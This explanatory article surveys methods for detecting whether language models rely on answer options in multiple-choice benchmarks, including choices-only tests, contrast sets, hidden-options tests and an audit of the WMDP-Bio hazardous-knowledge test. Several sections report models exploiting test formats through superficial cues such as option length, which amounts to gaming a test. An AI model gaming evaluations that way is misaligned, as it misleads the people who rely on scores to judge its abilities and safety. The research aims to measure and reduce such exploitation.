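# Detecting whether language models use the answer options in multiple-choice benchmarks

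## How multiple-choice items are posed to models, and what using the options means

A multiple-choice benchmark is a collection of exam-style questions, each with a short list of possible answers, one of which counts as correct. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure what language models know and can work out. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The multiple-choice format is popular largely because it is easy to mark, since a script only has to compare one letter with another. MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects.

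A letter alone gives little evidence of how the model arrived at it. When the right answer is C, a model that knows the subject well and a model that outputs C by default earn the same point. Telling such cases apart requires terms for the parts of a question and a clear idea of what a model has already processed when it answers.

### The parts of an item

An item is one question together with its options. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flaws in benchmarks, divide it into a stem (the question part), a set of choices, one best answer among them, and the distractors, which are all the remaining choices. The answer key records the letter of the best answer. The following item is a light rewording of one that Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, use as an illustration:

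> What is a desert environment like?
>
> A. dry and covered in grass
> B. lush and tropical
> C. arid and parched
> D. damp, dry and lush

The correct answer is C. According to Balepur and colleagues, an item like this should show whether the test-taker can understand the question, recall the relevant facts and deduce which choice is correct. A shortcut is any way to reach the correct letter without using the knowledge or skill the item is meant to test.

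### Reading off the answer

Accuracy on multiple-choice items depends on both the model and the rule used to turn its output, either text or probabilities, into a choice. Molfese and colleagues describe the process in two steps. The model *f* receives the stem *q* and the options *C* and produces an output *t* = *f*(*q*, *C*). An extraction rule *s* then yields the chosen option *ĉ* = *s*(*t*). Accuracy is the share of items on which *ĉ* equals the key.

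Under one common scoring rule, the model doesn't generate any text. The prompt ends in "Answer:", and a script looks up the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the next position and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that some studies treat the space before the letter as a separate token and others do not. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, cite measurements by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which the handling of spaces changed accuracy by up to 11%.

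Another rule takes the first token the model generates. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, this differs from the letter-probability rule only when the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are picked, is above zero. That holds as long as one of the option letters is the most probable token. If the model begins with "Sure", the letter-probability rule still returns a letter, but the first-token rule returns nothing usable.

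Guo and colleagues built a prompt that makes this problem extreme. It quoted a reading-comprehension item, then asked the model to forecast whether 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of 100 readers would answer correctly if they saw only a short note about the passage. On 118 of 120 such prompts, the most probable next token for the small open model Qwen3-4B was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted item instead. It was never the start of one of the five numbers. A script that rescales the tiny probabilities of the numbers still produces a forecast. In a further test on 240 passages, such forecasts ranked right and wrong reader answers no better than chance (a mean AUC of 0.49 across three Qwen3 models, where 0.5 is chance). Ordinary benchmark prompts ask for the same letters that the script scores, so the failure should be rarer there, but it could not be detected from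 the score alone. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend checking how much of the total probability falls on the permitted answers.

In the third kind of readout, the model writes a reasoning trace, the text that comes before its final answer, and then search patterns or a second language model extract the letter of that answer. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a second model, which is told not to solve the question and can return a letter, "no answer" or "multiple answers".

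These readouts can disagree on a single item. In an example from Molfese and colleagues, a model writes freely about low rainfall and concludes that the most probable answer "may be C". A human reader and an extractor model both record C, the search patterns match nothing, and the letter probabilities give A. When the prompt requires a fixed format, the model writes D and every method records D. To see how often such disagreements occur, the team had people identify the intended answer in 1,000 responses from eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured each method's agreement with these human readings using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and here has a maximum of 100. Letter probabilities scored 94.1 when the prompt fixed the answer format and 74.7 when it did not. The better extractor model scored 98.4 and 95.8 in the same two conditions, but only 89.7 on responses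 with step-by-step reasoning.

Some of those responses have no single answer to extract. One trace places most Venus figurines in Europe, which is option A, but ends with "B. Africa". When Molfese and colleagues constructed 1,000 traces with this kind of contradiction, the same extractor flagged only 1.9% of them as invalid.

In older models, the letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer far more often. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in six models tuned to follow instructions. On MMLU they differed on 9.0% of items for Mixtral 8x7B and on 51.4% for Llama 2 7B. On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B exceeded 60%, partly because the model refused to answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were more robust to perturbed prompts, except in a model whose two readouts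 already matched. Laboratories have long since replaced these models, but a finding about how a model uses the options may still not hold for a different readout. A result from letter probabilities, for example, may not hold for the same model after it writes a page of reasoning.

### What the model has processed before it answers

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that process text under a rule called causal masking: information flows from earlier tokens to later ones and never back. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, state the rule as

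hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ),

where x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far and hₜ is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes at position t.

When the desert item is posed in its usual order, with the stem first, the hidden states of the stem depend only on the stem and any instructions before it. They are the same whatever options follow. The states at option A can also depend on A, and those at option D can depend on all four options. The model can therefore compare A with C only at the tokens of C or later. The last position of the prompt, from which the model produces its first output token, has access to the whole prompt.

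Experiments that change this order show how much it matters in practice. Ok and Lee used reading-comprehension items and placed the passage either before the stem and options or after them. Across 21 decoder-only models, average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with the passage last, which is nearly the same as with no passage. The models could still reproduce the options word for word about 95% of the time, so they still had access to them. Models without causal masking, which read in both directions, showed a gap of only 0.02 points. This is good evidence that the masking causes the effect, but it concerns the position of a passage, and only the equation applies directly to the stem.

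In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) ran multiple-choice benchmarks with the question first and with the options first. They then repeated the entire prompt, so that every token in the second copy came after the whole item. Repetition helped more when the options came first. This fits the equation, because when the question comes first, the model already processes each option in light of it, and a second copy has less to add.

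The rule has exceptions. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) describes a variant in which prompt tokens can draw on later tokens in the same block, and Ok and Lee found almost no order effect in Dream, a model that generates text by diffusion. A reasoning trace also loosens the constraint in ordinary models, because its tokens come after the prompt and can draw on all of it. Leviathan and colleagues observe that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the request. When a trace restates the stem, the model computes new states for the stem that can draw on the options.

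An ordinary model with the whole item in its prompt processes every option before it produces any output. It can answer before reading the options only if the evaluator withholds them. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) contains prompts that do this. The model first gives a short answer to the stem alone, and a matching step then selects the option closest to that answer.

When the options are in the prompt, the network processes them, so saying that a model did not use them can only be a weaker claim. It may mean that their content did not affect the choice, so the model would have picked the same letter if the options had said something else. Or it may mean that the choice was fixed before the model began its written discussion of the options, which experiments with forced answers and probes try to detect. These claims are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. For example, a model could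 compare all four options inside the network, settle on C before writing a word, and then write a paragraph on each option that has no effect on its answer.

### Four ways to reach the letter C

*Choosing by letter or position.* The model outputs C because it favours that letter or the third position, regardless of the content of the question and options.

*Choosing from cues in the options alone.* Option D of the desert item contradicts itself, so a guesser can discard it without seeing the stem. Balepur and colleagues give an example with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink in the list, which bypasses what the item tests. It might instead notice that the other three do not degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question, which still draws on what the item tests.

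The model can *answer from the stem and then match* its answer to an option. For example, it arrives at something like "very dry, with little rain" and looks for an option that means the same.

The model can *work backward from the options or eliminate them* by trying each one against the stem. Grass does not cover a desert, and a desert is neither tropical nor damp, which leaves C.

A model may combine these methods on one item. For example, it may get the answer "dry" from the stem, find that both A and D contain "dry", and then use elimination to choose between them.

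Two conditions help distinguish the ways a model might choose an answer. Content dependence means that the model's choice changes when the meaning of the options changes, not just when their letters or order do. Comparison of options is a stronger condition, which requires that the choice depend on weighing the options against one another. If a model compares options, rewriting a distractor can move its choice away from an option whose wording is unchanged.

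| Process | Content dependence | Comparison of options |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by letter or position | No | No |
| Choosing from cues in the options alone | Yes if the cue lies in the meaning; no if it lies in the form, such as length | Yes for a cue such as the odd one out in meaning |
| Answering from the stem, then matching | Yes, at the matching step | Only if several options fit the answer loosely |
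| Working backward or eliminating | Yes | Yes for elimination; no if the model stops at the first option that fits |

Neither condition measures competence. Picking the only drink in a list satisfies both but requires no knowledge of recycling, and an expert who knows the answer may find it among the options without comparing them. Whether a model can compare the options also depends on how the evaluator poses the item. *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (2026) describes a format in which the model scores each candidate without the others in its input. The only comparison happens afterward, when the evaluator's script picks the highest score.

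### Which of these count as solving the item

A well-prepared student answers many exam questions by working out the answer first and then finding the option that matches, using the options only to record the answer. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) found that multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for performance without options as long as the models reasoned only before the options appeared. It is therefore not a defect in itself for a model to do little comparing of the options.

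Some stems can't be answered without the options. A sample item in Leviathan and colleagues asks which of four combinations is a mixture rather than a compound. Many mixtures exist, so the question has no definite answer without the options. Such stems are common. Raman and colleagues filtered MMLU-Pro, a harder successor of MMLU, to remove items whose stems referred to the options or broke off mid-sentence. This left 7,130 of 12,032 items, though they concede that the filter probably removed some convertible items as well. They advise benchmark writers to make the stem answerable on its own.

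Working backward from the options is harder to judge, because it depends on what the item was meant to test. If the stem is "Solve 3x + 7 = 22" and the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6, a model can find the answer by substituting each number, without doing any algebra. But one item in Molfese and colleagues asks which of four statements about the function f(x) = x³ + 2x² − 9x − 18 is true. Checking the statements is the whole task, so a model that ignored them would not be answering the question.

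Researchers disagree about whether to treat use of the options as exploitation by default. Raman and colleagues count any accuracy lost when the options are removed, after a correction for guessing, as exploitation of the test. Most of it does not seem to come from models working out an answer and then picking the closest option. That pattern appeared in about 23% of the items that reasoning models got right with the options and wrong without them. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, are more lenient, though the models they studied score well above chance without the stem. They count elimination and recalling facts about the options among the skills that items normally test, and call only the use of superficial cues a shortcut. The desert item supports their view, since rejecting "covered in grass" takes knowledge of deserts,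 but the equation supports Raman and colleagues, since a model that can only substitute numbers would fail it without the options.

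## Tests that hide the question

The most direct check for cues in the options is a choices-only test, in which the model sees the options but not the question. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the options or from the model's memory of the item. In the desert item, for example, a guesser who has ruled out the self-contradictory option D might favour C, "arid and parched", because it is the only option that pairs synonyms.

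### Running the test and choosing a baseline

The evaluator deletes the question from every item, leaves the options in their usual order and format, and asks the model for a letter. A few solved examples, also without questions, usually come first because options alone make an odd prompt. The evaluator scores the letters against the ordinary answer key and compares the accuracy with a baseline.

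Random guessing on items with K options gives an accuracy of 1/K, but answer keys can be lopsided. If C is correct on 30% of the items, a model that always outputs C scores 30% without any information about the options. The majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent correct letter, is a safer comparison than 1/K because the solved examples in the prompt may reveal that letter.

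The method comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In 2018 Adam Poliak and colleagues trained models on the hypothesis alone. These models couldn't compare the hypothesis with the premise, but they often beat the majority baseline because the people who wrote the hypotheses had left patterns in the wording.

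In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) applied the idea to prompted language models. They ran four open models on MMLU, on ARC's science questions, and on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a short description. The prompts held between 5 and 25 solved examples. When a model gave an impossible letter such as E, they scored the answer 0.25, the expected score of a random guess. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, choices-only accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline. Llama 2 70B had the largest gain, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. In the later study by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, the much newer GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC from the options alone.

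### Prompting a model and training a classifier

A prompted model can learn what correct options look like in a given benchmark from only a handful of examples. A classifier trained on a large set of items with the question removed can learn much more. Prompting therefore measures how well a particular model uses the options without such training, whereas training a classifier measures how well the correct answer can be predicted from the options once their patterns have been learned.

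Fine-tuning a model to answer without the question can give a much higher score than prompting it with the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without the question. They trained it on a benchmark's own training items where it had any, and otherwise on a random half of the test items, keeping the other half for evaluation. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per item, Qwen3-4B scored 23% without the question when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning.

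| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy of the trained classifier | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (no image either) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

Chandak and colleagues treat these accuracies as a lower bound on the share of items that a model could solve without the question. That is slightly too generous, because some of the hits are luck. Suppose the classifier finds the answer on a share s of the items and guesses evenly on the rest. Its accuracy is then

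a = s + (1 − s)/K, so s = (a − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K).

The last column of the table shows the scores corrected with this formula. The correction changes the order of the benchmarks. MMLU has a higher raw score than SuperGPQA but a lower corrected score.

A better classifier might score higher than even the corrected figures. For two options in random order, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of the pair (correct option, distractor) and that of the same pair swapped. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. An accuracy of 83% on TruthfulQA v2 implies a TV of roughly 0.66 or higher.

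GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag filtered to remove flawed items, after prompted models reached up to 70% on the original without the question. Filtering lowered prompted models' choices-only accuracy, but the trained classifier scores 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. The filter therefore removed cues that prompted models used and left others in place. An evaluator who only prompted models would have missed the remaining cues and concluded that the filtering had worked.

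Machine-written options are a likely source of these cues. In HellaSwag, people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the distractors, so a classifier may only need to recognize machine prose. MMLU-Pro added distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU, and the corrected figure rose from 19% to 34%. But differences in authorship can't explain all the cues. Chandak and colleagues also tested an imitation of MMLU made with YourBench, a tool that generates entire items from a document. A model wrote both the right and wrong options, and the classifier still reached 61%.

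### Taking away the image as well

The MMMU-Pro result is striking because its items are supposed to test whether models can read images. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in medicine, where a high score on image questions can be mistaken for evidence that a model reads scans. They collected 7,706 items from six datasets and gave open models different parts of each item. The middle column below shows averages over 13 model configurations.

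| What the model saw | Six datasets | Repaired 1,000-item subset |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 26.59% |
| Question and options | 53.96% | 5.21% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 28.47% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 12.33% |

Removing the image lowers the score by less than 9 points, so the ordinary score is weak evidence that a model reads the image. Prompted models score much lower when they see only the options. A trained guesser again did better than the prompting results suggest, reaching 57.78% on MedThinkVQA, where chance is 20%, and 51.66% on the JAMA Clinical Challenge, where chance is about 25%. It also received the name of the source dataset and some features computed from the options, so its input included slightly more than the strict test allows.

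Wang and colleagues then filtered and repaired 4,432 candidate items and kept 1,000 as the benchmark MedQA-MM. The 5.21% accuracy in the right-hand column is too low to show that this fixed the problem. On MedThinkVQA, one of the three sources of the subset, random guessing would score about 20%. Accuracy this far below chance suggests that the selection favoured items that models had answered wrongly without the image, and the team did score candidates for difficulty and dependence on the image. A new model with different answering patterns might well score higher on the same items without relying more on the image.

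Scores are also slightly lower with the full input than with only the image and options, so the question text seems to hurt. A judge model attributed 32 of 300 sampled errors to interference from the question text. In a separate sample of 70 errors, the most common cause was a fault in the item or its data, with 29 errors, so the low scores on the subset partly reflect bad items. Wang and colleagues call the subset "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts.

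### What models do with the options alone

A high choices-only score shows that information is available, but it leaves open what kind. *Artifacts or Abduction* tested three explanations.

One possible explanation was that the models had memorized the test. To check, Balepur and colleagues gave models the stem but made the options useless by leaving them blank, omitting them or printing the correct answer four times, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could answer. Accuracy with these prompts exceeded the majority baseline only once, and only slightly. Exact memorization is therefore an unlikely cause, although this check would not detect a model that had learned the items with the options in a different order.

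The models might also have judged each option on its own, for instance by distrusting any option that contains "always". To test this, the team showed the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. To compare the results with ordinary four-way accuracy, they gave a model 1/n points if it accepted n options including the right one, nothing if it accepted only wrong ones, and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, the scores were lower than when the models saw all four options together. Part of the choices-only accuracy therefore depends on comparing options, such as by spotting the odd one out. On HellaSwag the results were mixed, and Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time.

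The explanation that complicates matters most is that a model may work out the question from the options and answer it, which is much of what the item requires. When the team asked models to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it, accuracy on ARC and MMLU was close to that of the plain choices-only prompt. To check whether the models were ignoring their own questions, the team replaced those questions with random ones, and accuracy dropped in 11 of 12 cases. They then read a sample of Llama 2's questions on ARC. In 43 cases, the invented question had an answer among the options and the model chose the correct option. Of those 43 questions, 42% matched the original in meaning.

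For BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues turned this into a screening procedure:

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each see the options, reason step by step, choose an answer and guess the missing question.
2. A judge model compares each guessed question with the real one.
3. A model counts against the item if it chose the correct option but guessed a different question. The tool flags the item when a majority of the three do so.

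In the soda-can example, a model that picks the can because it is the only drink would count against the item, while one that infers a question about recycling would not. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share of suspect items drops from 83% to 6% once correct guesses at the question no longer count against an item. HellaSwag stays at 31%, and GoldenSwag, which was meant to repair it, again looks no better, at 34%. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are both at 12%. For MMLU-Pro, that is well below the 34% from the trained classifier, as expected, since fine-tuning can pick up regularities of form that three prompted models would miss.

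The judge, GPT-5, is decent but fallible. It agreed with the human verdict on 82% of 271 labelled items (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61). A more serious weakness is that a model may produce a matching question by recalling the item from training instead of inferring it. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA online, so the 6% could be too low. The procedure can also err in the other direction, because a model may guess a closely related question and use real knowledge to answer it, and the tool would still count that as a shortcut.

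### Whether models use the cues when they can see the question

Tests that hide the question don't establish how a model answers an ordinary test, because a model that can guess an answer from the options alone may still use the question when it is there. For the same reason, an evaluator can't subtract choices-only accuracy from full accuracy and treat the difference as a measure of knowledge.

A contrast set gets closer to the ordinary situation. It pairs questions that have the same options but different answers:

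> What dries the washing on a line? A. the sun B. the rain
>
> What fills a barrel under a gutter? A. the sun B. the rain

A rule that looks only at the options picks the same option both times, so it gets one item right and one wrong. Its accuracy over the set is therefore 50%, whatever cue it relies on, and a model has to use the question to do better.

Writing such pairs by hand is slow, and pairs written by a model could introduce new cues. Balepur and Rudinger, in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024), mined them from existing items. They started with 7,611 questions from six commonsense and science datasets and linked two questions when the correct answer to each closely matched a distractor of the other. For example, a question with the answer "rain" and the distractor "the sun" would link to a question with the answer "the sun" and the distractor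 "rainfall". Each link yields a pair of questions with two options that are plausible for both. They chose the largest set of links in which no question appears twice, which gave 820 questions.

Balepur and Rudinger ran 12 models, from families such as Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, on the original questions and on the contrast set. A model that ranked high because of cues in the options should fall in the ranking on the contrast set, where those cues don't work, but none fell markedly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. This means that about four and three of the 66 pairs of models, respectively, changed order. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that choices-only ability does not mainly explain the rankings, even though most of the models could beat chance without the question.

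This is good evidence about leaderboards but weaker evidence about individual answers. If all 12 models relied on cues about equally, they would all lose about the same amount of accuracy on the contrast set and their ranking would not change. The contrast items have two options each, while the originals had between two and eight, so accuracy on the two sets is hard to compare directly. A model that uses the question when the options contain no cues may also still rely on cues when they are present.

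BenchMarker reports similar evidence for newer models. Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When shown the question, the models averaged 73% on flagged items and 77% on the others, with each of the 12 benchmarks weighted equally. If the cues helped the models much, the flagged items would probably be easier. But those items may be harder for some unrelated reason, which would hide a benefit from the cues.

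Removing a cue and leaving the rest of the item alone tests whether the cue matters while the question is present. In their medical study, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 make small edits to items whose correct option was conspicuously longer or more specific than the distractors, keeping the question, image and correct letter. Across 306 pairs of original and edited items, the scores of 17 model configurations fell by 6.58 points on average. Models chose the edited distractor 9.47 points more often and the untouched distractors 2.87 points less often, as expected if they had been using length as a cue. Removing words such as "always" or "only" from distractors lowered scores by 3.50 points, and removing telltale phrases of location or direction lowered them by 4.77.

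Models therefore respond to the form of the options even when they see the full item, at least on items selected for strong cues. It is less clear how much of the 6.58-point loss is due to length alone, because a longer, more specific distractor may also be more believable. Expert reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edited items medically valid, which rules out severe damage to the items but not a small rise in difficulty. The loss is compatible with the stable rankings because a drop of a few points shared by most models would barely reorder them.

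### Auditing a test of hazardous knowledge

WMDP-Bio is a safety benchmark of four-option biology questions, used as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone make biological weapons. Researchers use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model, so a low score is the goal. A model that guesses well from the options will look more dangerous than it is, and a method that did erase the knowledge may look like a failure. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test, warned instead that in this format a model that has memorized a concept may score as well on a question as one that understands it.

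The options contain many clues to the correct answer. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, so always choosing it scores 17 percentage points above chance without using a language model or any knowledge of biology. Options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear, and the small model gemma-2b-it tends to choose them regardless of the other options.

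The same work reports a strict version of the choices-only test. Four options have 24 possible orders, and gemma-2b-it answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 when it could see the question. On 39 of those, it was still right in every order when it saw only the options. A preference for one letter can't explain this, because a model that always answers A is right in only 6 of the 24 orders. If the threshold is lowered to 20 correct orders, the number rises from 39 to 72.

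In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology, and tested whether the models stayed ignorant under later attempts to teach them. They needed a cleaner measure because they had trained their unfiltered comparison model only until it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, so even a modest number of guessable items could obscure the difference between models that knew the material and models that didn't.

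O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options from WMDP-Bio without the questions. All three picked the correct answer on 405 items, or 31.81% of the benchmark. Three models guessing independently at random would all be correct on about 1 item in 64, or about 20 items. Even three models that always picked the same letter would all be correct on only about a quarter of the items, if the answer key is balanced. The researchers dropped the 405 items and kept the other 868 as a subset they call WMDP-Bio Robust.

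The filter removes an item only if all three models succeed, so it keeps items that one or two of them could guess, and some cues probably remain. It may also remove some sound items. A model that recognizes the one workable laboratory method among four options is using knowledge that WMDP-Bio is meant to detect, but the filter does not distinguish this from choosing the longest option.

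## Tests that hide the options until the model has reasoned

A hidden-options test reverses the choices-only test by showing the model the stem and having it reason before any option appears. If a model gets the desert item right only when the four descriptions are in the prompt, the options contributed something, which could be a superficial cue, a reminder of a fact, or just the wording that the answer key expects.

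In the simplest version, the evaluator never shows the model the options and grades its free-form answer. In a two-stage version, the evaluator shows the options after the model has finished reasoning, and the model picks one.

### The conditions Raman and colleagues compared

Raman and colleagues ran both versions on 27 models, ranging from Qwen2.5 0.5B to OpenAI's o3, and 15 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks, such as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, originally asked for free-form answers, and their multiple-choice versions use generated wrong options.

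| Condition | What the model sees while it reasons | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No options | Stem | Writes a free answer |
| Options before reasoning | Stem and options | Reasons, then picks an option |
| Options after reasoning, one token | Stem | Sees the options and outputs a letter at once |
| Options after reasoning, second round | Stem at first, then stem and options | Reasons again, then picks an option |
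| Options only | Options | Reasons, then picks an option |

Other conditions added a none-of-the-above option. The one-token condition was the standard two-stage test for ordinary models, while reasoning models got the second round.

To grade free-form answers, the team's script first compares numbers, rounding the reference answer to as many decimals as the model gave. If the answers are not plain numbers, it converts both to formulas and checks whether their difference simplifies to zero. The team also filtered both MMLU and MMLU-Pro to remove questions whose stems depend on the options, and removed MMLU questions with duplicate options. These steps make the comparison cleaner, but the grading method suits numbers and formulas much better than phrases like "arid and parched".

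The gap figures date from the October 2025 version of the study. Raman and colleagues give the same counts of models and benchmarks in their summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, but no revised figures. They also report a new finding, that the wrong option a model chooses often misrepresents the mistake it made. This matters to test writers who design each distractor to match a typical error, because a model that chose the distractor for a forgotten minus sign may have made some other mistake.

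### Correcting the gap for guessing

To allow for lucky guesses, Raman and colleagues define the measure

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k,

where A_MC is the accuracy with the options in view during reasoning, A_FT is the accuracy of free-text answers without options, and k is the number of options per item.

The first part, A_MC − 1/k, is how far the model scores above chance on the multiple-choice test. The second part is how far above chance it would score if it used the options only to record its free answers and guessed on everything else. The guessing formula used for the trained classifiers gives such a model a score of A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k, and subtracting 1/k leaves A_FT(k − 1)/k. E is therefore zero when lucky guesses account for the whole difference between the two formats, and positive when the options raise the score by more than that.

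As an invented example, take 100 items with four options each. A model gets 90 right with the options and 60 without them. Guessing on the other 40 would bring in 10 more, for a total of 70, but the model scores 90. The formula gives the same excess:

E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20.

Lucky guesses explain a third of the 30-point raw gap. A weaker model guesses on more items, so luck explains more of its raw gap. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models lost an average of 31.3 points when they had to answer 2,576 medical questions without options. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score 55%, so guessing alone would account for 15 points of such a drop.

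The largest drops in that study were for two models specialized in medicine, MedGemma 4B (40.0 points) and MedGemma 27B (37.6 points). *From Small to Large* takes this as a sign that medical training makes models rely more on the options. The evidence is weak, because the next largest drop was 36.8 points, less than a point smaller than MedGemma 27B's, and a difference in how often the models had to guess could produce a gap of that size.

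E is also a net figure. If seeing the options lets a model correctly answer 25 items it would otherwise miss, but leads it to choose a distractor on 5 it would otherwise get right, E reflects only the difference of 20 items.

### What the options add for large models

Raman and colleagues report gaps of 30 to 40 percentage points for models above about 50 billion parameters. Most leading open reasoning models also gained more from the options than any non-reasoning model did.

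A fairly innocent explanation would be that the options let a model recover from small errors. If it calculates 4.9 and the options are 2, 5, 9 and 14, it will correctly pick 5. This pattern fits only about 23% of the items that reasoning models got right with the options but not without them. Individual reasoning models ranged from 21% to 31%. Non-reasoning models varied far more, from 18% for Qwen2.5 14B to 86% for Gemma 3 12B. Even 23% may overstate the role of near misses in reasoning models, because with four options, a wrong number unrelated to them would be closest to the correct one roughly a quarter of the time.

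Evidence from environmental science suggests a larger role for choosing the option nearest to a wrong answer. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares the option a model chooses with the output of a program the model writes without seeing the options. When the program's output was far off, the model often reached the same wrong value in its multiple-choice response and then chose the nearest option. In the clearest cases, the model stated that its value was not among the options.

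These results don't necessarily conflict. How often a wrong value leads to the right option depends on how far apart the options are. Also, in the environmental study the wrong value could be read in the same response that chose the option, while Raman and colleagues compared separate runs, in which a model may make different mistakes.

Cues in the options explain some of the gain too. Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance when it saw only the options. Some non-reasoning models scored below chance, mostly on benchmarks with generated options, apparently because the cues pointed toward distractors. Thirteen points is much less than the gain of 30 to 40, although that gain is for bigger models and the two figures can't simply be subtracted. Much of the gain could therefore come from methods that need both the stem and the options, such as substituting each number into an equation. Raman and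 colleagues also found that making the wrong options harder did not reliably remove the advantage.

### When the model can reason again

A free-text score can be too low because the grading script fails to recognize a correct answer. The two-stage test avoids this problem because the model matches its own answer to an option. But the test works as intended only if the model has little opportunity to solve the item again once it sees the options.

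To make ordinary models do their written reasoning before seeing the options, Raman and colleagues allowed them only one token of output afterward. A model can still compare the options internally before it produces the letter, but it can't write out an elimination or try each option in an equation.

A reasoning model usually writes a new trace after it sees the options and before it answers. If it failed to solve 3x + 7 = 22 in the first round, it can substitute the options 3, 4, 5 and 6 in the second, and the final letter doesn't show which round produced the answer. The second round also adds computation, which may raise the score even if the model never works backward from the options. A high two-stage score from a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that it could have solved the problems without the options.

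The team's results fit this account. They gave each model credit for an item if it was right in either its free answer or the two-stage test, which should make up for most failures of grading and matching. The three largest non-reasoning models still scored higher when they could see the options from the start, which is good evidence that access to the options during reasoning helped them. Reasoning models had a higher combined score than they did with the options visible from the start, as expected if the second round of reasoning helped.

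Raman and colleagues avoided this problem with Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched off. When they switched it off for the second stage only, these models again did better with the options shown from the start, by a wider margin than the non-reasoning models. If reasoning had stayed on in the second stage, the test would not have detected this effect.

Cutting off the second round has a drawback, because models sometimes fail to match their own answer to the right option. Llama 3 8B gave a correct free answer and then picked the wrong letter less than 1% of the time, while Qwen2.5 32B did so 67.5% of the time. Results also depend on what does the matching. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, hiding the options hurt accuracy mainly when a script matched answers by similarity of meaning, and less when a language model matched them.

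In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), models answered questions about images, then received their own free answers together with the image and the options. Their choices still varied with the format of the prompt. A wrong letter in the second stage may therefore come from matching the free answer to an option, not from the reasoning before it.

### Other reasons for a positive E

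Raman and colleagues call the excess exploitation, but a positive E has several possible causes, and some have nothing to do with test-taking tricks.

Strict grading is the easiest to demonstrate. In *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained with a reward for correct multiple-choice answers scored 39.34% on multiple-choice questions and 9.96% on free answers under the plain automatic measure. When a language model judged the free answers, the score rose to 46.33%. Depending on the grader, the model therefore appears either to lose 29 points without the options or to gain 7. The script used by Raman and colleagues tolerates rounding and rewritten formulas, so it should be less prone to marking correct answers wrong, and their combined scores give some protection. Chandak and colleagues recommend another remedy, answer matching, in which a language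 model compares each free answer with the reference.

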